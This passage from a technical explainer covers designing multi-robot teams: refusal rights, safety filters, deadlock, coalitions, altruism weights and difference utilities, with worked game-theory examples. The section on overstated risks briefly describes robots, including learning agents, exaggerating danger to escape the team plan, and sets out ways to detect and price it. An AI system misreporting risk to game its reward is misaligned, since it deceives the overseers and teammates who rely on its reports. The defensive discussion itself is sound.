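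The right to refuse resembles a floor inside the team utility, except that the member applies it using its own information. It can therefore protect A where a floor would not, such as when the executive thinks the gap is passable but A can see fresh debris in it. The right is harder to use than a filter, because the member must predict what it would get from the whole plan and what it would get alone, while a filter checks only the next moment. Designers can use both, allowing refusals before the mission and running a filter during it.

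Letting members refuse also conflicts with using lotteries. Every pursuer has reason to join a draw for the lead, but the one that loses then has reason to refuse. The team can therefore use lotteries only if the right to refuse ends once the lot is drawn.

### Robot boats that add up their behaviours

Many marine robots now use a counterpart of the mixed method. They run several *behaviours* at once, each of which scores every available heading and speed, and pick the option with the highest weighted sum of scores. The scores can have several peaks, so the boats in Paine, Bizyaeva and Benjamin's *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025) search across intervals of options instead of climbing to the nearest peak. As in the steering example, the sum favours a compromise when the score curves are wide and one behaviour's preferred option when they are narrow.

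*Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution* (Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues, 2026) tested such boats on a river. Eight boats had to reach 40 simulated swimmers in a 100-by-60-metre area. Each boat added up three behaviours: reaching swimmers, obeying right-of-way rules and staying in the area. A safety filter could then override the result. It was designed to keep the boats 13 metres apart, on the assumption that any other boat might turn towards them at full speed.

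Each of three trials had two runs. In one, the boats used a rescue behaviour trained in simulation. In the other, they used a simple hand-written behaviour that steered towards the centre of the swimmers they sensed. The table shows the totals across the three trials.

| Total over three trials | Trained behaviour | Hand-written behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmers reached within 300 seconds, out of 120 | 111 | 115 |
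| Distance travelled | 6.9 km | 8.7 km |
| Encounters at 4 to 8 metres | 12 | 8 |
| Encounters within 4 metres | 1 | 8 |
| Boats that left the area, out of 24 | 11 | 6 |

The boats avoided collisions, but they often came much closer than 13 metres. A filter's guarantee holds only if its model of the boats is right. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that river currents, which their model leaves out, can push boats into each other. They ran no river trials without the filter, so the results don't show how many collisions it prevented.

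Some boats left the area because the weighted sum sometimes let the rescue behaviour outweigh the one for staying in bounds, which produced wide turns near the edge. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest giving the boundary more weight. A designer could also make the boundary a second constraint in the filter, but a boat may be unable to meet both constraints at once, even if it could meet each separately, for example when another boat pins it against the boundary. Wu (2026) reports in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* that with three robots, rules that keep every pair safe still allow positions from which a collision is unavoidable.

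An owner can change the weights without retraining the boats. Gonzalez and colleagues simulated four rescue boats among eight others that got in their way, and shifted the weight between rescuing and following right-of-way rules in steps of 10%. Among the best settings, those with more rescues also had more near misses. An owner might accept more near misses when time is running out, but probably not the risk of a collision, which is a reason to keep a filter behind the weighted sum.

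### Flickering between modes

A robot flickers when it keeps switching between the team's plan and its own. This could easily happen in the 1986 game if a pursuer's own incentive covers only obstacles in its path. Turning to 60° takes the obstacle out of its path and removes the incentive, so the pursuer turns back towards the evader and meets the obstacle again. Noisy sensors can also cause flickering. If the threshold is 10 metres and readings vary by a metre, the decision may reverse at every step near that distance. In a log, flickering appears as many very short stays in each mode.

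The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, using different thresholds for starting and stopping. The pursuer could start avoiding the obstacle at a distance of 10 metres and resume the chase only when the distance exceeds 12.5 metres. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, such a gap guarantees a minimum time between switches.

The designer can also impose that minimum directly, as a *dwell time*. *Gain-Scheduling Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Nonlinear Systems with Linearized Operating Regions* (2025) notes that this may delay a necessary switch. For a pursuer, the dwell time should therefore apply only to leaving avoidance mode, so that a pursuer that has just resumed the chase can still swerve at once.

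Some systems need neither remedy. Industrial plants use selectors that pass on the larger or smaller of two control signals. According to *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026), more than 60 years of experience show that well-designed selectors usually switch smoothly.

Smoothing the sensor readings can be dangerous, though it seems like an easier fix. In the tests in *The Space-Time Transform* (2026), standard safety filters produced extremely jerky commands. Smoothing the signal before it reached the filter removed the jerks, but the filter could no longer influence the vehicle, and none of the runs stayed safe.

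### Deadlock

Robots that give way to each other may deadlock, with all of them stopping for good. A safety filter can also trap a single robot. If an obstacle lies exactly between the robot and its target, the smallest safe change to the command may be to slow down, so the robot comes to rest in front of the obstacle. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) deals with resting points of this kind. A deadlock can be recognized by robots standing still while they have work left to do.

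Between robots, the cause is often symmetry. Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, point out that two similar robots at a narrow doorway have the same incentives and information. Unless something breaks the symmetry, they may both wait, or keep advancing and retreating together.

A fixed order of priority would break the deadlock, but then a breakdown of the first robot could hold up all the others. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, use a softer preference. A central controller keeps each robot's acceleration close to what that robot would choose alone, but a table of numbers sets which robot in each pair should tend to yield. They prove that the robots can't all come to a permanent stop before the crossing if one robot has priority over every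 other and each would accelerate from a standstill on its own. In a simulation, the favoured robot broke down 10 metres before the crossing, and the other robot crossed first.

### Too many exceptions at once

A plan may survive one departure but not several. Suppose ten boats guard a harbour and the plan needs at least seven. If each boat leaves its post 10% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than seven remain only 1.3% of the time. If instead a false alarm drives all ten away together 10% of the time, the plan fails 10% of the time. Departures that cluster in the log suggest a common cause, and a few spare boats do little to protect the plan from one. A better remedy is to let boats in immediate danger leave at once and make the others ask the executive, which releases them one by one.

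Filters have a related problem in crowds, where one robot may have to avoid several others at the same time. A team of 20 robots has 190 pairs to keep apart. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, simulated teams of 6 to 12 vehicles with different engine strengths. When each pair of nearby vehicles split the work of avoiding a collision equally, at least one vehicle had no command that met all its obligations in 51% of control steps.

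Sah and Keshavan then shifted the work from hemmed-in vehicles to those with more room to manoeuvre. This cut failures to 6.2% of steps, close to the 5.6% of a fully central filter. Vehicles came too close in 24 of 160 runs, down from 118. The method still needs a central program to calculate the shares, and it doesn't prevent deadlock.

### Overstated risks

If a member can leave the plan by claiming danger, it can gain by exaggerating the danger. A robot that learns from its own reward might discover this by trial and error, and an agent that works for a separate owner might do it on purpose. The sign of exaggeration is that a member claims danger more often than its teammates do in the same positions.

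Chandra and colleagues describe a measure that could help find such members. The designer simulates the same situation with and without one robot and adds up how much the other robots' commands change. A robot that makes others give way far more than its position explains is worth examining.

When the executive can see the same obstacles, the simplest remedy is to let it calculate the risk itself. When it can't, the designer can charge for exceptions. Chandra and colleagues mention planners in which robots bid for paths in an auction. If the highest bidder goes first and pays the second-highest bid, a robot has no reason to exaggerate. Suppose A would lose 8 points by waiting at a door and B would lose 5. With honest bids, A goes first and pays 5. If B bids 9, it goes first but pays 8 to avoid a loss of 5. This works only if the payment matters to whoever sets the bids, so it suits robots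 with different owners better than a fleet with a single owner.

### Coalitions

Even if no member gains by leaving alone, a group may gain by leaving together. Suppose each pursuer earns 6 from the detour, but any two could earn 7 each by hunting as a pair. The right to refuse, as defined so far, does not cover this case, because it compares the detour only with the 4 that a pursuer gets alone. This shows up in a log as the same members repeatedly leaving together.

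*Cooperation in Subset Team Games* (Peterson, 2018) gives a test that covers groups. The designer subtracts what each group could get on its own from what it gets within the team. If the result is negative, the group does better alone, and the team may break up. Here, each pair gets 12 from the detour and would get 14 without the third pursuer, so the result is −2.

Changing how the team shares its rewards may solve the problem. In one of Peterson's models, the value of a team's work grows faster than the resources its members put in. Suppose the value is the square of the total resources, and three members put in 1, 1 and 4. The team earns 36. An equal split gives each member 12, so the largest contributor would leave, because it can earn 16 alone. A split in proportion to contributions gives the largest contributor 24 and the others 6 each, so no member or pair can do better by leaving.

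But sometimes no split of the points will keep every pair from leaving. If each pair of pursuers can earn 14 on its own, keeping all three pairs in the team takes at least 21 points, and the detour yields only 18. The designer must then find a better joint plan, get the members to commit before they know their alternatives, or let the pair leave.

A split can also be useful. Hager and Durrant-Whyte expect sensors whose readings lie far apart to form coalitions, which may overlap, and two clusters of readings may mean there are two objects. Paine and colleagues build such splits into the plan by having each boat form an opinion about which sub-team to join, based on what it observes and on its neighbours' opinions. The designer can set the neighbours' influence so that boats tend to join the same sub-team or spread across several. The boats can act without all agreeing.

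## Setting what each member maximises

A member leaves the team's plan when an alternative gives it higher utility. A designer who writes the members' utilities can remove much of this incentive in advance, in two ways. *Altruism weights* add a share of the other members' utilities to each member's own. A *difference utility* credits each member with the change its own action makes to the team utility.

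### Altruism weights

With altruism weights, member *i* maximises

vᵢ = uᵢ + Σ γᵢⱼuⱼ,

where the sum covers all the other members. The weight γᵢⱼ is how much *i* counts a point of *j*'s utility beside a point of its own. If every weight is 0, members pursue only their own utilities, and if every weight is 1, they all maximise the plain total. The formula uses uⱼ rather than vⱼ, so *i* doesn't also count *j*'s concern for others.

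Descriptions such as "half altruistic" can mean very different weights. In Mao and colleagues' pursuit study, each of the four boats learned from a blend of its own reward and the team's average. An even blend puts 0.625 on a boat's own reward and 0.125 on each teammate's, so γ is only 0.2. A member that puts half its weight on its own cost and half on the sum of everyone else's has a γ of 1.

The weight a plan needs depends on what a member gains by leaving it and what the others lose. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with two robots that can each cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is robot A's payoff.

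| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the other robot does, defecting earns a robot 1 point more than cooperating and lowers the other's score by 3 points. Without altruism, each robot therefore does better by defecting. Once the altruism weight γ reaches 1/3, defecting no longer benefits a robot, and above 1/3 each robot cooperates regardless of the other's action.

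*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* applies the weights to the logarithms of the payoffs, which links altruism to the Nash product. Cooperation is then stable once γ reaches

ln(5/4) / ln(4/1) ≈ 0.16.

The threshold is lower because the logarithm makes the victim's fall from 4 to 1 much larger than the defector's rise from 4 to 5. But logarithms also make it harder to escape from mutual defection. A robot that starts to cooperate alone lowers its own payoff from 2 to 1 and raises the other's from 2 to 5, which is worthwhile only if γ is above ln(2) / ln(5/2), or about 0.76. If γ is between 0.16 and 0.76, the robots stay in whichever state they start in, mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

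Tripling A's points raises A's threshold weight from 1/3 to 1 in the plain version but leaves it at 0.16 in the version with logarithms. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves the plain threshold at 1/3 but raises the one with logarithms to 0.29. Logarithms therefore suit members whose utilities have a natural zero but no common unit.

The paper also reports results for teams of seven agents on Cleanup, the river-cleaning game. With all weights at 1, agents trained on logarithms collected about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for agents trained on the plain sum, only two of which learned to harvest. Among the teams trained on logarithms, however, a weight of 0.7 gave the most apples, and a weight of 1 gave the fewest and the least equal division. A second, less stable training method did best at 0.5, so the exact best weight probably won't carry over to other tasks.

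### Unequal weights with one team goal

Members can have unequal weights and still pursue the same total. In *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, which builds on Hamilton's rule, each robot has a value λᵢ, and the weights are γᵢⱼ = λⱼ/λᵢ. Multiplying robot *i*'s formula by λᵢ gives

λᵢvᵢ = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ.

The right-hand side is the same for every robot, so any change of path that raises one robot's vᵢ also raises this weighted total. The total is a linear pool, apart from the scale of the weights. The scheme is therefore a form of global control in which each robot plans its own path.

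This works because the weights are ratios of fixed values. If the two robots have values of 40 and 15, the robot worth 15 counts a point for the other as 2.67 of its own, and the robot worth 40 counts a point for the other as 0.375 of its own. If the weights don't follow this pattern, the team may have no stable plan.

*On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) studies players who share resources, such as roads or servers, that slow down in proportion to the number of users. If any two players give each other's costs the same weight, and no player gives another's cost more weight than its own, there is always a stable set of choices that doesn't require players to randomise. For each condition, Bilò gives a three-player game that breaks only that condition and has no such set.

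Even when all robots pursue the same total, they may not reach its maximum. In the exploration method, robots take turns choosing and announcing a path, and no turn can lower the weighted total if each robot finds its best reply. This procedure leads to the best joint plan if the total is a smooth, strictly concave function of all the robots' paths together. If the total is strictly concave in each robot's own path but not in all the paths together, the proof guarantees only a person-by-person optimal plan, meaning one that no robot can improve by changing its own path alone.

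The paper's own exploration model probably fails the stronger condition. It represents each hazard as a bell-shaped bump, so a robot does well if it passes on either side but badly if it drives through the middle. A concave function can't dip like this between two good options. The proofs also assume exact best replies, but the robots find only approximate ones.

In simulation, four robots mapped a flat area with two known hazards. The tests compared altruistic robots with selfish ones across five sets of robot values, with 50 runs each. The altruistic teams mapped the area about as well as the selfish ones, and their robots generally kept further apart. In the high-value and mixed teams, altruism also reduced the risk to valuable robots. In one illustrated run, the two robots worth 15 explored near the hazards, which spared the two worth 40.

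In teams whose robots all have the same value, every altruism weight is 1. The simulations don't test mixed-value teams with every weight set to 1, so the better spacing in those teams may come from cooperation in general rather than from the robots' values. A demonstration with small wheeled robots showed that real machines can follow the plans while a safety filter runs, but it didn't compare altruistic robots with selfish ones.

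The formulas also count a robot's value, λᵢ, twice, because each robot's utility multiplies its risk by λᵢ and the weighted total multiplies that utility by λᵢ again. The risk to a robot worth 40 therefore has a weight of 1,600, compared with 225 for a robot worth 15. That makes the first robot's safety about 7 times as important, although its value is only 2.7 times as high. The second multiplication also makes the same patch of map worth 2.7 times as much when the more valuable robot explores it. A designer can avoid both effects by keeping λᵢ in the risk term and setting every altruism weight to 1.

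### When altruists share roads with selfish drivers

Adding altruistic members to a selfish population can make everyone's average result worse. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proves this with a network of three parallel roads. In minutes, the example works as follows:

- the first road always takes 20 minutes
- the second takes 20 minutes times the share of all drivers on it
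- the third always takes 10 minutes, but half the drivers may not use it.

If everyone is selfish, the barred drivers can take the second road and the others the third, so every trip takes 10 minutes. If the barred half becomes fully altruistic, the choice changes. A driver on the second road spends 10 minutes there and adds 10 minutes in total to other people's trips. An altruist counts both, so the first road, which takes 20 minutes, is equally good. If the altruists move there, the selfish drivers can take the second road, which still takes 10 minutes. The altruists have then doubled their own travel time without helping anyone, and the average rises to 15 minutes.

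The example depends on ties, but small changes to the travel times remove them. If the first road takes 19.5 minutes and the third takes 10.5, the bad outcome is the only stable one, and the average trip takes 14.75 minutes, compared with 10.5 if everyone is selfish. The problem disappears if everyone becomes altruistic, because the drivers who can use the third road then leave the second to those who can't.

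Brown's limits apply to networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. If delays rise linearly with traffic, a mix of altruistic and selfish drivers can take at most 1.5 times as long in total as an entirely selfish population. That exceeds the price of anarchy for the same roads, which is 4/3. The worst case occurs with an even mix, and with 10% altruists the limit is 1.1. The limit is higher when delays rise more steeply. If they rise with the fourth power of traffic, it is 3 for an even mix.

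Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, show that in the same kind of network, extra altruists never increase the total delay if every driver may use every route. In the example, altruists who had access to the third road would take it, because they would delay nobody there. The result can also fail if rules forbid certain combinations of roads, because such rules can recreate Braess's paradox, in which an added road slows everyone down. The owner of an altruistic delivery fleet should therefore check whether its vehicles are barred from roads that other drivers can use.

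### When everyone is altruistic

Universal altruism makes the best plan stable, but it can also make bad plans stable. Suppose three robots share a charger that costs 90 a day, while a charger that costs 6 a day stands unused. The users of a charger split its cost equally. A selfish robot would switch and cut its own bill from 30 to 6. A robot that minimises only the team's total cost would stay, because switching alone would raise the total from 90 to 96. If all three robots are altruistic, the team keeps paying 90 a day, although it would pay only 6 if they switched together.

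Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, show that the loss in such cost-sharing games has no upper limit under full altruism. They also give an example with delays, which can be described as three robots in a warehouse. Each robot has its own aisle and door. An aisle takes 2 minutes for each robot that uses it, and a door takes 1 minute for each. A robot can use its own aisle and door, or the other two aisles and the next robot's door.

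If all three robots take the short route, each needs 3 minutes, for a total of 9. If all three take the long route, each needs 9 minutes, for a total of 27. A selfish robot would switch from the long route to the short one, because switching alone cuts its own time from 9 minutes to 8. But the switch adds 1 minute to the other two robots' combined time, so the total stays at 27 and a fully altruistic robot has no reason to switch.

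This example is the worst possible case when delays are linear. The table gives the worst cases for such games as multiples of the lowest possible total. In the second row, players put half their weight on their own cost and half on the others' costs (γ = 1).

| Players | Best stable outcome | Worst stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1.58 | 2.5 |
| Half-and-half weights | 1 | 3 |

Bilò notes that the improvement in the best outcome slightly exceeds the deterioration in the worst. Which one matters depends on how the team arrives at its plan. If an executive can work out the best plan and announce it, altruism helps, because no member then wants to deviate from it. If members find a plan by themselves, altruism may leave them stuck with a worse one than selfishness would.

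The trap doesn't exist in every game. If each member picks one resource from the same list, such as one server from a shared pool, Chen and colleagues report that the total in the worst stable outcome falls from 4/3 of the lowest possible total to that lowest total as altruism increases. This holds only if members don't randomise their choices. If they do, the total in a stable outcome can be nearly twice the lowest possible at any level of altruism.

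Giving members different weights can remove a bad plan without an executive. Suppose robots A and B meet at a narrow door, and A carries the more urgent load. The first number in each cell is again A's payoff.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 1, 1 | 7, 0 |
| A waits | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |

If both are selfish, both go and the total is 2. If both have a weight of ½, either order is stable, so the total may be 7 or 5, and raising both weights to 1 doesn't change that. But if A has a weight of 0 and B has a weight of ½, A always goes and B's best reply is to wait, so the only stable outcome has a total of 7. Swapping the weights sends B first and lowers the total to 5. Agent-specific weights therefore help only if the designer knows who should give way, and they always make the same member wait.

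### When the team's reward is hard to learn from

Agents that learn by trial and error may do better with less altruism for a different reason. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) divided six agents playing Cleanup into three pairs. Each agent learned from a blend of its own reward, its pair's average and the group's average.

| Own reward | Pair's average | Group's average | Mean reward per episode |
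|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 230.3 |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 305.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 299.4 |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 249.8 |

Adding 20% of an agent's own reward to the group's average raised the mean by 33%. This is more self-interest than it sounds, because an agent then counts another's apple at only 0.4 of its own. With purely shared rewards, four agents typically cleaned and two picked apples, while in the better teams two cleaned and four picked. Agents that learned only from their own rewards did worst.

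The loss must come from learning, not from the wrong objective, as in the comparison of logarithms with the plain sum. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 25 agents, where actions have much simpler effects, the same researchers found that agents with fully shared rewards did learn to cooperate with everyone, which is the best possible result.

Radke and colleagues suspect *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which actions produced a reward. A follow-up, *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023), explains why sharing rewards can first help and then hurt. A lone agent gets no reward for cleaning. With a teammate in the orchard, it gets a share of the apples, so it can learn that cleaning leads to reward. But as the team grows, an agent may receive much the same reward whatever it does. In the extreme case, all its actions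 return the same reward and it can't learn which is best.

The results on altruism are compatible because they involve different conditions. Weights of 1 are the best setting if every member has them, the members can coordinate on the best plan, and each can tell what its own action contributed. Brown's mixed traffic doesn't meet the first condition, and the robots at the expensive charger don't meet the second. The Cleanup agents have trouble with the third, which is the problem difference utilities address.

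### Difference utilities

A difference utility is the team utility minus what the team utility would have been without the member's action:

Dᵢ = G(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − G(∅, x₋ᵢ)

Here G is the team utility, xᵢ is member *i*'s action, and x₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions. The symbol ∅ means that *i* does nothing, as when a robot stays parked. The designer can use a fixed default action instead.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this approach at NASA around 2000. They called an early version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. They wanted each member's payoff to be *aligned* and *learnable*. A payoff is aligned if a change in the member's action raises it exactly when that change raises the team utility. It is learnable if it depends strongly on the member's own action compared with the actions of others.

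The proof of alignment takes one line. If member *i* switches from action *x* to action *y* while the others keep doing the same, its difference utility changes by

[G(y, x₋ᵢ) − G(∅, x₋ᵢ)] − [G(x, x₋ᵢ) − G(∅, x₋ᵢ)] = G(y, x₋ᵢ) − G(x, x₋ᵢ).

The subtracted term stays the same when the member switches actions, so it cancels, and the member ranks its actions exactly as the team utility does. This works only if the subtracted term doesn't depend on the member's own action.

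Suppose two robots, A and B, can each watch the left or right half of a yard. The left half has 10 cells worth watching and the right half has 6. The team's score counts each watched cell once, even if both robots watch it.

| A watches | B watches | Team utility | Cells A watches | A's difference utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Right | Left | 16 | 6 | 6 |
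| Right | Right | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If each robot maximises the number of cells it watches, both choose the left half and the team scores 10. The difference utility gives A nothing for watching cells that B already watches. When B is on the left, A raises both the team utility and its own difference utility by 6 if it moves from left to right. When B is on the right, A raises both by 10 if it moves from right to left.

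With only two robots, the difference utility is no easier to learn from than the team utility, because B's choice changes either utility by 6 or 10 points, as much as A's own choice does. The difference utility has an advantage when the team includes members whose work doesn't overlap with A's. Suppose 100 other robots patrol distant yards, and each has an even chance of finding 10 extra cells or none. Their combined score then has a standard deviation of 50 cells. If A learned from the team utility, it would have to try each half about 550 times to reduce the random error in its comparison to 3 cells, half the 6-cell difference it is trying to detect. The subtraction removes all that variation, so one try of each half is enough while B stays on the left.

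Designers can use the same subtraction with altruism weights below 1. They replace each uⱼ in a member's formula with the change that the member's action makes to uⱼ. The member still ranks its actions as before, but it no longer gets credit for results it had no part in. The weights determine how much the others' objectives count in the member's formula, and the subtraction makes the member's effect on those objectives easier to detect.

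### The bar problem and recent uses

Wolpert and Tumer tested their idea on a version of the bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. Each agent chooses one night of the week to visit a bar, which is less enjoyable when it is too empty or too full. Agents that learned from difference utilities came close to the best total. Those that learned from the team total improved more slowly, and those that received an equal share of their night's value did badly.

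To see why equal shares fail, suppose 140 people each choose one of seven nights, and a night with *x* visitors is worth x × exp(−x/5), which is highest at 5 visitors. If visitors share their night's value equally, everyone prefers the emptiest night, so 20 people come each night and the week's total is about 2.6. The best plan puts 5 people on each of six nights and the other 110 on the seventh, for a total of about 11.0.

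Difference utilities lead people towards that plan. With 20 people on each night, a visitor who stays put lowers the value of that night by 0.059, while moving to another night, which then has 21 people, lowers its value by only 0.051. The visitor's utility is therefore higher for crowding a night that is already bad. The team total rises, but only 30 people enjoy their evening and the other 110 have a miserable one.

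Designers still use this subtraction. In *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, the information part of a robot's utility is how much its path reduces the map's uncertainty, given the other robots' paths. The planner uses a linear approximation of this reduction, so the proof of exact alignment doesn't cover it. The loss that Karam and colleagues assign to a team that lends out a robot is the same kind of difference.

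### Limits of the subtraction

The designer must be able to work out what would have happened without the member. In the yard, the designer only has to count the cells again. In Cleanup, the designer has to estimate how many apples would have grown if one agent had not cleaned. A team of 16 language-model agents would need 17 runs of the task instead of one, because the task has to be repeated without each agent in turn. Language models also vary from run to run, which would bring back much of the noise that the subtraction should remove.

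Difference utilities don't add up to the team utility, which matters if the designer wants to pay each member's owner that member's difference utility. If two robots must both push to open a gate worth 10 points, each has a difference utility of 10, and their owners would receive 20 in total. If either robot could open the gate alone and both push, each has a difference utility of 0, so neither owner would receive anything, even though at least one robot had to push.

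The proof of alignment also covers only changes by one member at a time. So if no member can raise the team utility by changing its own part of a plan, the plan is also stable under difference utilities. The robots at the expensive charger would stay there, because a robot that switched alone would still add 6 to the bill.

Chen and colleagues study games like watching the yard, in which an extra contribution never lowers the team's result and adds less the more the team already has. In these games, every stable plan achieves at least half of the best possible result if each member receives at least what it adds to the team's result and the payoffs together don't exceed that result. Difference utilities meet both requirements. Adding altruism doesn't change the one-half limit.

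For example, suppose A can watch either of two equally valuable rooms, while B can watch only the first. If A is in the first room, B adds nothing by joining A there, and A gains nothing by moving to the second. The team may keep watching only one room when it could watch both.

### The difference utility inherits sacrifice

A difference utility ranks actions as the team utility G does, so it inherits every flaw in G. If the designer left the loss of a robot out of G, it is missing from each Dᵢ as well. If G is a linear pool in which the others' gain outweighs one member's destruction, each member will accept that trade too.

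In the pursuit example, suppose B and C would earn 4 each by hunting alone if A did nothing. A's difference utility is then 20 − 8 = 12 for leading the close chase and 18 − 8 = 10 for the detour. A therefore prefers to lead the chase, although it is destroyed and its own utility is 0 instead of 6. A log of difference utilities would show only the 12, so the designer has to log each member's own utility separately to see who bears the losses.

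Replacing the linear pool with a protective formula helps protect A, because A's difference utility is calculated from G. Under the maximin rule, G is 6 for the detour and 0 for the chase. If A's inaction leaves G at 0, its difference utility has the same values, so A prefers the detour. A safety filter or a right to refuse can also protect A, since these limit what a member may do, whatever payoff it maximises.

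### Choosing between them

A designer can choose in five steps:

1. Test the team utility for missing losses and repeated sacrifice. Difference utilities will reproduce any flaw, and so will altruism weights of 1.
2. Find out who controls the payoffs. If one owner sets them all and the members have no interests that need protecting, start with difference utilities. If members act for different owners, use altruism weights that those owners accept.
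3. For difference utilities, check that the team can estimate the result without each member at a reasonable cost. If it can't, share rewards within small groups, or mix some of each member's own reward into the team's, and compare several blends by the team utility.
4. For altruism weights, calculate the smallest weights that make the intended plan stable. If selfish agents will use the same resources, simulate the mixed population and compare it with an entirely selfish one.
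5. Start the team from several different plans. If it gets stuck in a bad one, have the executive announce a better joint plan, because neither method gives members a reason to leave a plan that only a joint change can improve.
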